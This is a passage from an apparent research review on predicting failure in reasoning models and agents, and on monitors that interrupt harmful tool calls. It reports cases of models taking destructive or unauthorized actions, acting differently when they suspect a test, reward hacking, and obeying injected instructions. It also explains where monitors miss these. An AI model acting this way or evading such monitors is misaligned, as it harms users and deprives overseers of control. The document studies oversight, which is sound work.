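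DeepSeek-R1 also backtracked less often when the probe stayed confident. In 215 of 522 solutions, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These solutions contained 0.020 backtracks, reconsiderations or sudden realisations per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts is too strong for a difference of about two to one. Shifts in the probe tended to come before written reconsiderations for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, but after them for GPT-OSS.

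### Settled, confident and right

A stopping signal may track any of three quantities:

- whether the answer will stay the same if the model continues
- how much probability the model gives to the answer now
- whether the answer is true

TERMINATOR's training labels concern only the first of these, and DEER measures the second. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) also studies the first, by looking for the point in a solution after which further steps no longer seem to affect the final answer. It finds that models consider other answers before that point. First-step probes, by contrast, are meant to predict whether the answer will be right.

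The usual test of an early-exit method is whether accuracy stays the same, but this mainly tests whether the answer would have changed:

accuracy with early exit − accuracy with full reasoning = P(right at the exit, wrong at the end) − P(wrong at the exit, right at the end)

An answer that would have stayed wrong does not affect this difference, so a perfect detector of settled answers would reproduce the model's accuracy and all of its errors.

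The three quantities come apart in cases like these:

| Case | Will the answer stay the same? | Is the model confident? | Is the answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 applies Python 2 rules to a question about Python 3 | no | yes, about 90% by the probe | no |
| Qwen3-8B recommends walking to a car wash | almost always | probably, as it does so in nearly every run | no |
| A model finds the right answer but later abandons it | no | it may be | yes |
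| A model keeps a lucky guess between two options | yes | no | yes |

In the Python example from *Reasoning Theater*, the model detected the difference between the two versions at step 38 and changed its answer. Stopping at 90% confidence would have prevented the correction.

### Trial answers that agree too early

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested how often agreement between trial answers means that the model has finished reasoning. In one maths problem, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the same wrong answer, 37, in ten consecutive trials. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped generation after 256 tokens. When allowed to continue, the model reached the correct answer, 46.

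This was common. The same model gave three matching trial answers without words of doubt in 1,477 of 1,500 solutions. The first answer to meet this condition was right in only 50.5% of cases, compared with 90.7% of the completed solutions.

Many of the early answers seem to be produced by the request for an answer. The researchers asked the model the same question in two wordings at the same point in its reasoning. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a solution and 16% of the time in the final third. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which the trial answers had agreed on a wrong answer, and found that the model had settled on that answer in only about a quarter of them.

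Requiring more matching answers before stopping reduces premature stops, but it also reduces the savings. With twelve matching answers, the rule still saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops locked in an answer that the model would later have changed. Had it continued, the model would have changed a wrong answer to the right one in 155 of those cases, a right answer to a wrong one in 16, and one wrong answer to another in 45. Requiring 30 matching answers cut the savings to 8%, and about 7% of stops still came before the model had finished changing its answer.

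*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) distinguishes these "premature exits" from failures in which the full reasoning would also have ended wrongly. Its method uses agreement only after new steps have stopped adding to the reasoning. Agreement between separate solutions is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement within one, because separate solutions can contain different mistakes. Repeated trials within one solution all start from the same earlier text, including any error in it.

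Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule, and none met any of the three accuracy and savings targets they had set in advance. DEER met all three, and in one setting it saved 28% of the tokens while losing 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, which included harder science questions, DEER lost 1.4 to 2.6 points for similar savings. Confidence at a well-chosen moment is therefore a better stopping signal than repetition, though the loss of accuracy varies with the model and the task.

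### Confidence that grows with thinking

If longer reasoning makes a model more confident in wrong answers, those answers will eventually pass a confidence threshold. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Since accuracy on these questions is always zero, any increase in the average gap between confidence and accuracy must come from higher confidence. The paper reports that the gap grew by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini between low and high effort, and by 2 points for Claude.

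*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes an example in which GPT-OSS-20B was at first uncertain about a factual question, then expressed steadily more confidence although it still lacked the information. With more reasoning, wrong answers appeared earlier in the text and recurred more often, frequently with invented details. An agreement rule could wrongly count this repetition as convergence.

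Missing information may be the main cause. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, but a system that could search for evidence reached 89.3%.

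On some tasks, longer reasoning reduces overconfidence instead. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found this for questions with several solutions, where the model has to find them all. More reasoning can turn up further solutions, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned.

Confidence is still some guide to correctness. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the stated confidence of five reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with their chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for other models. But on a task with graded difficulty, overconfidence increased as the questions became harder. A stopping threshold chosen on easy questions may therefore be too low for hard ones, where stopping early would save the most tokens.

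### A wrong answer that thinking rarely changes

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B a simple trick question: should a user who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away? The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

Over 210 runs with five system prompts, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving ten times, and made no clear recommendation in the other six. Reasoning hardly helped. The model recommended driving in nine of 105 runs with up to 4,096 tokens of thinking, and in one of 105 without. In one typical run, the reasoning covered walking speed and the weather and briefly raised the possibility that the car was already near the car wash, but did not pursue it.

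When Jo ran the experiment with a higher token limit, thinking no longer seemed to make the wrong answer less common. It had seemed to with the original limit of 1,024 tokens, but in 31 of those runs the limit had cut the model off before it answered.

Jo also tried to read the answer from the hidden states just before the model gave it, using a second model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second model's output was "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in "walk", but also in five of the six that ended in "drive". On unrelated prompts, it was "walk" only 17% of the time. This suggests that walking was the first model's default, but the second model's output did not predict which runs would end in "drive". The result also depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question.

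This example covers one question and one small model, and Jo did not test any early-exit method on it. Still, waiting for the answer to stabilise would not help here, because the model settles on a wrong answer. By contrast, most of the wrong agreements in Mo and colleagues' study were temporary, so stopping later would have helped. Catching a stable error requires outside evidence or a check of the premise that the model overlooked.

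### A predictor that learned the closing phrases

A probe can also be trained directly on correctness. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the first step in each solution at which the correct answer appeared, then trained a small recurrent network on the hidden states to predict, at each step, whether that point had passed. The network was right for 92% to 95% of steps in four models.

When the researchers used the network to stop Qwen3-4B-Thinking, it often stopped the model right after phrases such as "Final answer" or "In conclusion". The researchers conclude that the network had mostly learned to recognise these phrases instead of the moment at which the model solved the problem. If the model would later have corrected a wrong first answer, the network stopped it too soon.

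The high accuracy can hide this because most steps are far from the boundary and easy to classify, while early exit depends on the few steps around the first conclusion. On each of two maths benchmarks, accuracy fell by only one percentage point while the reasoning became 11% to 19% shorter. Such a predictor will look good if the model is usually right when it first writes "Final answer". The evidence that the network relied on the phrases comes from where it stopped, not from a test with the phrases removed.

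If newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, such phrases will become a less reliable sign of when a model settles on its answer.

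## How early failure shows in an agent's run

An agent works through a task in steps. At each step the model writes an action, such as a shell command or a web search, and then reads what the environment returns. A run can last a hundred steps, and the agent can reach a point where it can no longer succeed long before anything visibly goes wrong.

### The step that loses the task

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from the middle of failed coding runs to find when each run was lost. They replayed the recorded commands to restore the files as they were after step t, then had the agent continue several times, with new random draws and only the steps it had left. The share of continuations that succeed estimates the value V_t at that point, as with rollouts from a reasoning trace.

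The researchers distinguish three points in a failed run:

- The decisive step is the one with the largest drop, V_{t−1} − V_t.
- The point of no return is the earliest step from which the upper 95% confidence bound on V stays at or below 0.15.
- The first symptom is the first explicit sign of failure after the agent has started editing, such as an error message or a failing test.

If all n continuations from a point fail, the upper confidence bound on the success rate from that point is z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.645. Eight failures give a bound of 0.25, which is too high to declare the run lost, and 24 give 0.10. The researchers therefore ran 24 continuations before they declared a run lost.

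In one run, an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B tried to fix a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, and failed after 57 steps.

| Step | What happened | Successful continuations from there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent read the code of the class SubFigure | 9 of 32 |
| 6 | It searched for GridSpec, the wrong class, thinking that the spacing must be handled there | 0 of 32 |
| 17 | It first stated the wrong diagnosis in full | 1 of 16 |
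| 23 | It made its first edit | not given |
| 31 | It got the first explicit failure signal | not given |

Step 6 is both the decisive step and the point of no return, and it came 25 steps before the first symptom. The action was a harmless file search, but the idea behind it caused the failure, and the agent almost never gave up that idea afterwards. One continuation from step 17 did succeed, so "no return" means that recovery is very unlikely rather than impossible.

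The result also depends on how many steps the agent has left. In a coarser repeat of the test that gave every continuation the full 100 steps, the largest drop in this run moved to step 41. That version used only eight continuations per point, so some of the shift may be noise.

### How early runs are lost

In 47 failed runs of one agent, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through. For a second, weaker agent, the median was 27% over 60 runs. In the first agent's run-by-run results, the median point of no return came at about 48%, and the median first symptom at about 58% in the 40 runs that had one. In Qwen3's maths reasoning, the fatal step came later, at 70% to 75%.

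In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit. In about four in five decisive steps, the agent only read something, but the same was true of three quarters of all steps, so the type of action barely distinguishes decisive steps from the rest.

These medians describe a narrow set of tasks. The researchers ran the agent eight times on each of 150 tasks and kept only the 21 that it solved between two and six times. On most of the others, it either always succeeded or always failed. Some of the selected tasks may also have been harder than they looked. The agent solved one of them in two of the original eight attempts but in none of 24 later ones.

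The exact decisive step is also uncertain. In 30 of the 47 runs, the value fell over several steps, with no single dominant drop. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the right step in only 28% of repeats and came within three steps in 47%. The finding that these runs went wrong early is therefore more reliable than the step identified in any one run.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by annotating 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Faults entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. An agent detected the problem in a third of the runs but never removed the faulty state. AI tools helped with the annotation, so this is weaker evidence than the restarts.

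### What a judge marks as the mistake

Restarting takes an average of 331 continuations per run. Having a strong model read the run and mark the earliest error takes less computation. Shen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models as judges and had a human annotator with a software background label some of the same runs. They mixed in ten successful runs without saying so.

| Judge | Failed runs labelled "no mistake" | Labels at the decisive step | Successful runs given a mistake |
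|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 36 | 4 of 10 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 0 of 34 | 3 of 10 |
| Human annotator | 7 of 30 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 10 |

The two GPT-6 judges placed their labels at a median of 23% of the way through the run, close to the 28% for decisive steps, but they rarely picked the right step in individual runs. They agreed with each other in 52 of 57 runs, while GPT-5.5 and o3 agreed in only 21. Agreement between closely related judges is therefore poor evidence that a label is correct.

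Uncertainty about the decisive step cannot explain all of these misses. The researchers also restarted the agent just before and just after 95 of the steps the judges had marked. The success rate did not fall at 64 of these steps, and it fell by 0.2 or more at only four. With as few as 16 continuations on each side, the test could miss small drops, but it could not miss many large ones.

Part of the mismatch arises because the judges had to look for a thought or action that was wrong given the evidence so far. Searching for GridSpec was reasonable, and only the restarts show that this agent seldom recovered from it. Three of the four judges marked step 17, where the agent wrote out its diagnosis, and the fourth, o3, marked step 49, a test run that passed. Across all runs, 31% of the judges' labels fell on edits, compared with 6% of decisive steps.

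### Confidence is informative at the end

The agent's own uncertainty might give an earlier warning than a judge does. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The researchers also computed four measures from the token probabilities, including entropy.

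At the last step, stated confidence separated failed runs from successful ones with a mean AUROC of 0.85. No signal exceeded 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. Combining the signals in a trained classifier did not help.

Li and colleagues explain this by agents' changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with hard-to-find answers, agents explicitly changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for the laureate, then for both together, while its confidence fell from 70 to 55. It found the right man in the next step, and its confidence rose to 85. The early ratings mostly concerned searches that the agent then dropped.

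The timing of the improvement fits this account. In runs by one model, GLM-4.7, confidence just before the last change of direction predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.49 on hard questions and 0.57 on easy ones. Five steps after the change, the figures were 0.74 and 0.77. But those later steps are closer to the end of the run, when the agent has gathered more evidence, so the change of direction may not be the whole cause of the improvement.

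The wording of the prompt may also matter. In the main experiments, the prompt asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. Two other versions did ask about the final answer, and confidence was still weak early on, but these versions were tried with only one model.

Confidence halfway through a task was more informative for command-line tasks, where AUROCs were 0.66 to 0.78 for three models, than for web searches. A command can change files that later steps depend on, whereas an agent loses little by abandoning a web search. Agents also changed direction less often on command-line tasks.

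A different kind of monitor also did better halfway through web searches. GLM-5.1 checked the first half of GLM-4.7's runs for signs such as repeated failed searches and scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. At the end of the runs, GLM-4.7's confidence did better, scoring 0.93 against 0.81 for GLM-5.1.

### An early alarm is not yet a forecast

*TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports much earlier alarms. In failed runs by two Gemini models, the alarm typically went off within the first 3.3% to 12.5% of the run. The agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer in the τ²-bench benchmark.

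TRACER gives each step a risk score, which is the largest of four signals:

r_t = max(U_t, αR_t, βT_t, γM_t)

U is the average surprise of the content words, and R measures how closely the agent repeats itself. T is the mismatch in meaning between a tool call and its result, and M is the mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The weights α, β and γ set how much each signal counts. A run's score combines its highest risk value with the average of its highest few values, so one bad episode can raise it sharply.

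The early-warning result gives the time at which the score first crossed a threshold in failed runs, but not how often it crossed that threshold in successful runs. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would catch every failure immediately, but it couldn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

The whole-run results suggest that false alarms could be common. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on retail tasks, the alarm went off within the first 20% of the run in 97% of failed runs, but the AUROC over complete runs was only 0.67. If the early scores separate failures from successes as well as the complete-run scores do, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that catches 97% of failures would also set off the alarm in about 90% of successes.

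Li and colleagues' results contain a similar case. Halfway through a run, an alarm for confidence below 90 caught 96% of the failures, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, close to the 62% failure rate across all runs. TRACER's early crossings are therefore compatible with the weak AUROCs in *Last Step Matters*, because the crossings show how soon an alarm reacts in runs that fail, while AUROC measures how well a signal separates those runs from runs that succeed.

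### Hard tasks and failing runs

A signal can separate failures from successes simply because it tracks task difficulty. Bulut found this for maths reasoning, and Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested it for agents in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. They used public collections in which the same agent attempts each task several times, so they could compare failed and successful attempts at the same task.

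The usual AUROC calculation pools all runs. Fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs it compared came from the same agent on the same task, so the result depends almost entirely on differences between tasks or agents. On 80,036 coding runs, a score based only on how often an agent failed at a task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but exactly 0.5 within a task.

Monitors that read the run did little better within a task. One published system, Automata, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.81 on complete runs, but only 0.51 within tasks after one turn. Linear probes on the hidden states of two open-weight models averaged 0.51 within tasks over the first ten turns. For one of those models, the data ruled out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a weaker signal.

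The signal grew stronger as the run went on, at least for weaker agents. Among 63,657 runs by Llama 3 agents that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For an agent built on the larger and newer Qwen3-Coder-480B, the AUROC stayed at chance through 20 turns. In a third collection with 17 models, failures were easiest to predict for the weakest model, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If that pattern holds for frontier agents, their failures will be especially hard to predict early.

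These results bear on TRACER because both studies used τ²-bench. Scoring a run by how often the same agent failed on its other attempts at the task, without reading the run, gave a median AUROC of 0.86. TRACER scored 0.67 to 0.81 on complete runs. The agents differed, but task difficulty could account for TRACER's scores, and Tayebati and colleagues report no comparison between runs of the same task.

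Expressing time as a percentage of the run causes another problem, because the final length is unknown while the agent is working. Automata's AUROC was 0.63 at the 25% mark, but 0.57 at a fixed turn covering about as much of the run. The final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61. *TRACER* and *Last Step Matters* both use percentages, so their timings do not translate directly into a rule for live runs.

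Task difficulty does not confound Shen and colleagues' results, because every continuation of a run attempts the same task. They found that runs are lost early, which is compatible with monitors failing to detect failure early. The average decisive step in their study was step 29, while many of the monitors had read ten turns or fewer. Even a monitor that has read the decisive step has only an ordinary search or file read to judge, whereas restarting the run shows what the agent then does with it.

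### Problems that the agent names and ignores

Sometimes an agent writes down what is wrong and continues anyway. *Strained Coherence* (Pandya, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) defines this pattern as an agent explicitly naming a conflict and then taking a next action that does not resolve it. In one task, the agent had to work out which variables influence which, given that nothing influences the variable U. Its analysis produced two arrows pointing into U. The agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed the arrows without asking why the analysis had produced them.

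Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for such passages in 44 runs of command-line tasks by a Qwen3.5 agent. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 it did not flag. But in the failed runs, the median first flag came 84% of the way through, with nine steps left. With a Gemma agent, 75% of flagged runs failed, compared with 55% of the others, a smaller difference that could be chance.

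An agent can write down a problem well before the detector flags it. In a database task, the agent noted at steps 15, 25, 31 and 37 that a log file it needed did not exist. At step 38 it ran another check on the same database and continued with its original plan. A single such remark may be a normal part of investigating, so the detector often has to wait until the agent persists with its plan despite the problem.

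This detector raises few false alarms but misses many failures. The table compares it with the earlier signals. The false-alarm rates for confidence are estimates from the published averages.

| Signal and task | When | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACER, retail requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro | within the first 20% | 97% | not reported |
| Confidence below 90, research questions | halfway | 96% | about 88% |
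| Confidence below 90, research questions | at the end | 76% | about 17% |
| Strained coherence, command-line tasks, Qwen | first flag at a median of 84% | 54% | 6% |
| Strained coherence, command-line tasks, Gemma | first flag at a median of 83% | 35% | 18% |

A count of words such as "but", "however" and "wait" identified failing runs almost as well as the strained-coherence judge. Of the 16 Qwen runs with the most such words, 14 failed. Pandya and colleagues did not check the judge's flags against human labels, and they pooled different tasks, so the judge may partly be detecting long deliberation on hard problems.

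### Errors that come from a tool

An agent can also go wrong because a tool gives it bad information. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted one fault into each simulated task, such as booking travel or managing files. A loud fault produced an explicit error, for example a timeout or a missing tool. A quiet fault returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

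Six models reported a problem with the tool's result in 91.3% of trials with loud faults and 58.8% of trials with quiet ones. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked properly, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they identified a quiet fault. The measure covers only what the agent wrote immediately after the result, so an agent that noticed the fault later, or registered it without mentioning it, counted as not noticing.

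Reasoning models reported a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same family, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Telling two Claude models to check every result made no clear difference.

Noticing a fault was only weakly related to recovering from it. Kraishan counted a recovery when the run left the files, bookings and other records in the same state as a run without the fault. Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of the trials where they didn't. Those figures combine different types of fault. Within the same type, agents recovered somewhat more often when they noticed the fault, but the link was no longer statistically clear once Kraishan also accounted for the model. The measure misses an important harm, because an agent can leave every record correct and still tell the user a wrong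 number that it read from a faulty tool.

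## Interrupting an agent before a harmful action

A wrong answer is in the text as soon as the model writes it, but a harmful action happens only when separate software runs the model's finished tool call, such as a command to delete a folder. An error signal that appears after the model has written the call can therefore still come before the action.

Orgad and colleagues' probes detected errors best after the model had written its complete answer, which is too late to keep a wrong answer out of the text. But a tool call doesn't run until the model has finished writing it, so an error detected at that point can still be used to block the call. The software can also wait while a second model reads the call or a person approves it.

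The case for interrupting an agent on such a signal rests on four premises:

1. A signal of the harmful action exists before the call runs.
2. A monitor can read the signal in time.
3. The signal concerns this action, not just a risky situation.
4. Stopping the agent does more good than harm.

There is fairly good evidence that a signal exists, but less evidence that it singles out the harmful action. In some tests, interruptions made agents much worse.

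### Signs that a model treats its own action as a transgression

The most direct evidence on frontier models comes from Anthropic's system cards. For the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic studied transcripts in which earlier versions of the model had taken destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. Internal features that represent unsafe or rule-breaking behaviour were often active while the model took these actions.

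An active feature does not always mean the action is harmful. In one training task, the model had to delete files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered emptying the files, although this was a valid solution. In another case, features for policy violations were active while the model planned a way around a block, but verbal descriptions of the same activations suggested that the model regarded the plan as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the circumvention rather than a belief that it was wrong.

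Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal and "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them". Some of the evidence comes from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates hidden states into short descriptions. Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. A description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it.

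Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed "awareness of wrongdoing" among the patterns found with this tool. In this pattern, the model does something that it internally represents as wrong or against the rules but describes it as routine. A monitor that reads hidden states might catch cases that a monitor reading only the model's description could miss.

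The model also sometimes took a consequential action that the user had not requested, while internally representing the user as having approved it. An alarm that detects a sense of transgression would miss these cases, just as a detector of doubt misses a confident wrong belief.

These findings do not show how well the signs would work as an alarm. For the September card, Anthropic examined transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Estimating the false-alarm rate would require taking the same readings from a large sample of harmless runs.

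The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, links the readings more closely to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. A judge scores transcripts from 1 to 10 for each internal state, giving 6 or more only if the readings connect the state to a concrete choice. By this standard, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and this shaped a choice, in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

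cheema's objection is that the card gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The gap matters for interruption too. Whether it pays to stop an agent depends on how often the agent would do harm, and a rate measured in tests may be wrong for real use if the model acts differently when it suspects a test.

### How long before the call the signal appears

A sign that is active only during the action leaves little time to intervene, but that is enough if the software waits for a verdict before carrying out the action. Anthropic also found a sign one turn earlier in Mythos Preview. The researchers compared turns just before destructive actions with turns just before the model stopped to think, in otherwise similar transcripts. Before destructive actions, representations of positive emotions were stronger on average, and representations of negative emotions and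 of a careful, analytical character were weaker.

Steering the model had matching effects. Pushing its hidden states towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and act destructively more often, while pushing them towards frustration or caution did the opposite. The trace therefore seems to contribute to the action. But a difference between averages is weak evidence about any single run, and the same calm state may be common in harmless work.

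Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) found in *The Agent Knew* that forecasts of unauthorized actions are weak early (AUROC 0.58) and strong just before the call (0.94). At that later point, monitors that read the text do about as well.

The best moment to read a signal can also vary from model to model. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how work is scored. They then tracked an internal detector's score as the models reasoned. The score started high and then fell in the Llama model, but rose towards the end in the Qwen model. A detector that read only the opening would suit Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen. However, the detector had learned to distinguish a model fine-tuned on reward hacking from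 an ordinary one, so its score may partly reflect a model's training rather than what the model is doing at that moment.

Reading the signal need not take long. A linear probe uses hidden states that the model has already computed, and asking the model itself takes slightly more computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response and judges whether the conversation involves a harmful request. Because the model has already processed the conversation, the judgement takes only a few more tokens. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The method looks for misuse by users, not harmful actions by the model, and the 78% measures agreement with another classifier,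 but it shows that a check between a response and the next step can take little computation.

Much of Anthropic's published monitoring works too slowly to stop a harmful action. During most of Mythos 5's post-training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript, then had Claude sort the results and people review the most worrying ones. This helped find problems in training after they had occurred.

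Finding a harmful action after the fact can take months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search missed the transcripts that contained it, and the company identified them only in August. After finding the incident, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further cases as severe.

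According to the test instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that accepts this description may not represent its action as a transgression. A monitor that checks where the connection leads could catch the problem without information about the model's internal state.

### Exposure and commitment

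An alarm can go off before every harmful action and still predict harmful actions poorly if it also goes off before many harmless ones. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) separates two things that such an alarm might detect. In this study, exposure means that the agent has read a text containing instructions that did not come from the user, and commitment means that the agent goes on to write the unsafe tool call.

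Sinha tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with simulated office tasks. The agent read something suspicious in 240 of the 280 runs, then made an unsafe call in 141 of those and behaved safely in the other 99. Each run had three steps, with the agent's call at the third, so a warning could come at most two steps before the call.

A probe trained to separate the unsafe runs from all the others learned mainly to recognise exposure to the suspicious text. It gave an early alarm in all 141 unsafe runs, but also in all 99 runs where the agent read the text and behaved safely, and in 18 of the 40 clean runs. Its false-alarm rate across the safe runs was 84%, which a test on only the unsafe runs would not have revealed.

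| Detector | AUROC for exposure | AUROC for the unsafe call, among exposed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on unsafe runs against all others | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| The model's own forecast when asked | 0.985 | 0.615 |
| Probe retrained on exposed runs only | – | 0.853 |
| Text classifier trained on exposed runs only | – | 0.855 |

Retraining on exposed runs makes the probe rely on differences between agents that comply and agents that do not. Refitting the same simple probe on these runs raised its score from 0.672 to 0.763, and switching to a logistic regression raised it further to 0.853.

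Hidden states offered no clear advantage in predicting the call over the text classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and word pairs in what the agent has read. When Sinha grouped runs by user task, so that no task appeared in both training and test data, the scores dropped to 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for the text classifier. Hidden states were better at recognising exposure, and they could also help a monitor that has no access to the text.

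Results from other models also show that what a probe learns from a mixed training set can vary. In Mistral-7B, the probe trained on unsafe runs against all others predicted the unsafe call fairly well (0.835), but it ranked exposed runs as less suspicious than clean ones. In OLMo-2-7B, it detected both exposure and commitment. Retraining on exposed runs gave 0.896 for Mistral-7B and 0.912 for OLMo-2-7B.

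The setting makes prediction easier because the models decoded greedily, so the text before the call fully determined it. The logistic probe also transferred badly, scoring 0.572 on suspicious texts written in a different style and 0.684 on travel tasks. However, these tests contained only 33 and 15 unsafe calls, respectively. All three models had about 7 billion parameters, and a frontier model might be much better at forecasting its own behaviour.

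Once the model has written out a call, a rule that checks the tool's name catches every unsafe call in this experiment, because Sinha defined unsafe calls by the tool they name. In ordinary use, the same tool can send a permitted email or a forbidden one, so a monitor also has to check the recipient, the content and what the user has authorized.

Exposure therefore confuses these monitors in much the same way that difficulty confuses forecasts of wrong answers.

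### The last step at which stopping helps

A monitor that judges every action needs to learn when to speak up, as well as what to look for. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor that reads the task and the agent's history before each proposed action, and then chooses to continue, to ask for clarification or to stop. For training, they marked three points in each unsafe run:

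- the signal, the first step at which the risk is visible
- the boundary, the step that breaks the policy
- the last preventable step, after which stopping no longer averts the harm

Suppose an agent is preparing a report from customer records. At step 4 it proposes to share the report with an address outside the company. At step 6 it copies the records to a folder that outsiders can open, which breaks the policy. At step 8 it sends out the link. The monitor's choices would then earn these scores:

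| Steps | Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4–5 | clarification | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 6 | boundary | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 7 | after the boundary | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 8 | last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 9 onwards | too late | no score | no score | no score |

Even an accurate alarm at step 9 earns no credit, because outsiders already have the link. An alarm at step 2 loses a point, although the run ends in harm, because the agent has only opened customer records, which the task requires. A monitor that stopped the agent there would also stop every legitimate report. The scoring therefore penalises alarms that respond to exposure alone. Gu and colleagues also paired unsafe runs from their own simulated tests with harmless ones that differ in a single fact, such as a permission or a recipient.

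The 4-billion-parameter monitor reached a Youden's J of 53.0 across five safety benchmarks, compared with 46.2 for the best competing open-source monitor. Youden's J is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points, so a J of 53 could mean that a monitor flags 63% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones.

The scores depend on the accuracy of the marked points. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, annotated the runs, and choosing the last preventable step required it to judge what would have happened if someone had intervened. Shen and colleagues restarted coding agents and found that judges' labels rarely matched the step at which a run was actually lost. Harm from a single visible action, such as sending a link, should be easier to locate than the cause of a failed repair, but confirming this would require similar tests.

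### When an interruption pays

An interruption can rescue a run that would have failed, and it can ruin one that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox* (2026), Vasudev, Russak and colleagues ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicts failure during the run and triggers a correction. They define three rates:

- p, the share of runs that fail without the critic
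- r, the share of those failing runs that succeed with it
- d, the share of the otherwise successful runs that fail with it

The success rate then changes by

change = p · r − (1 − p) · d

Setting this to zero gives the failure rate above which the interruptions pay, by the same balance as for retrying flagged answers:

p\* = d / (r + d)

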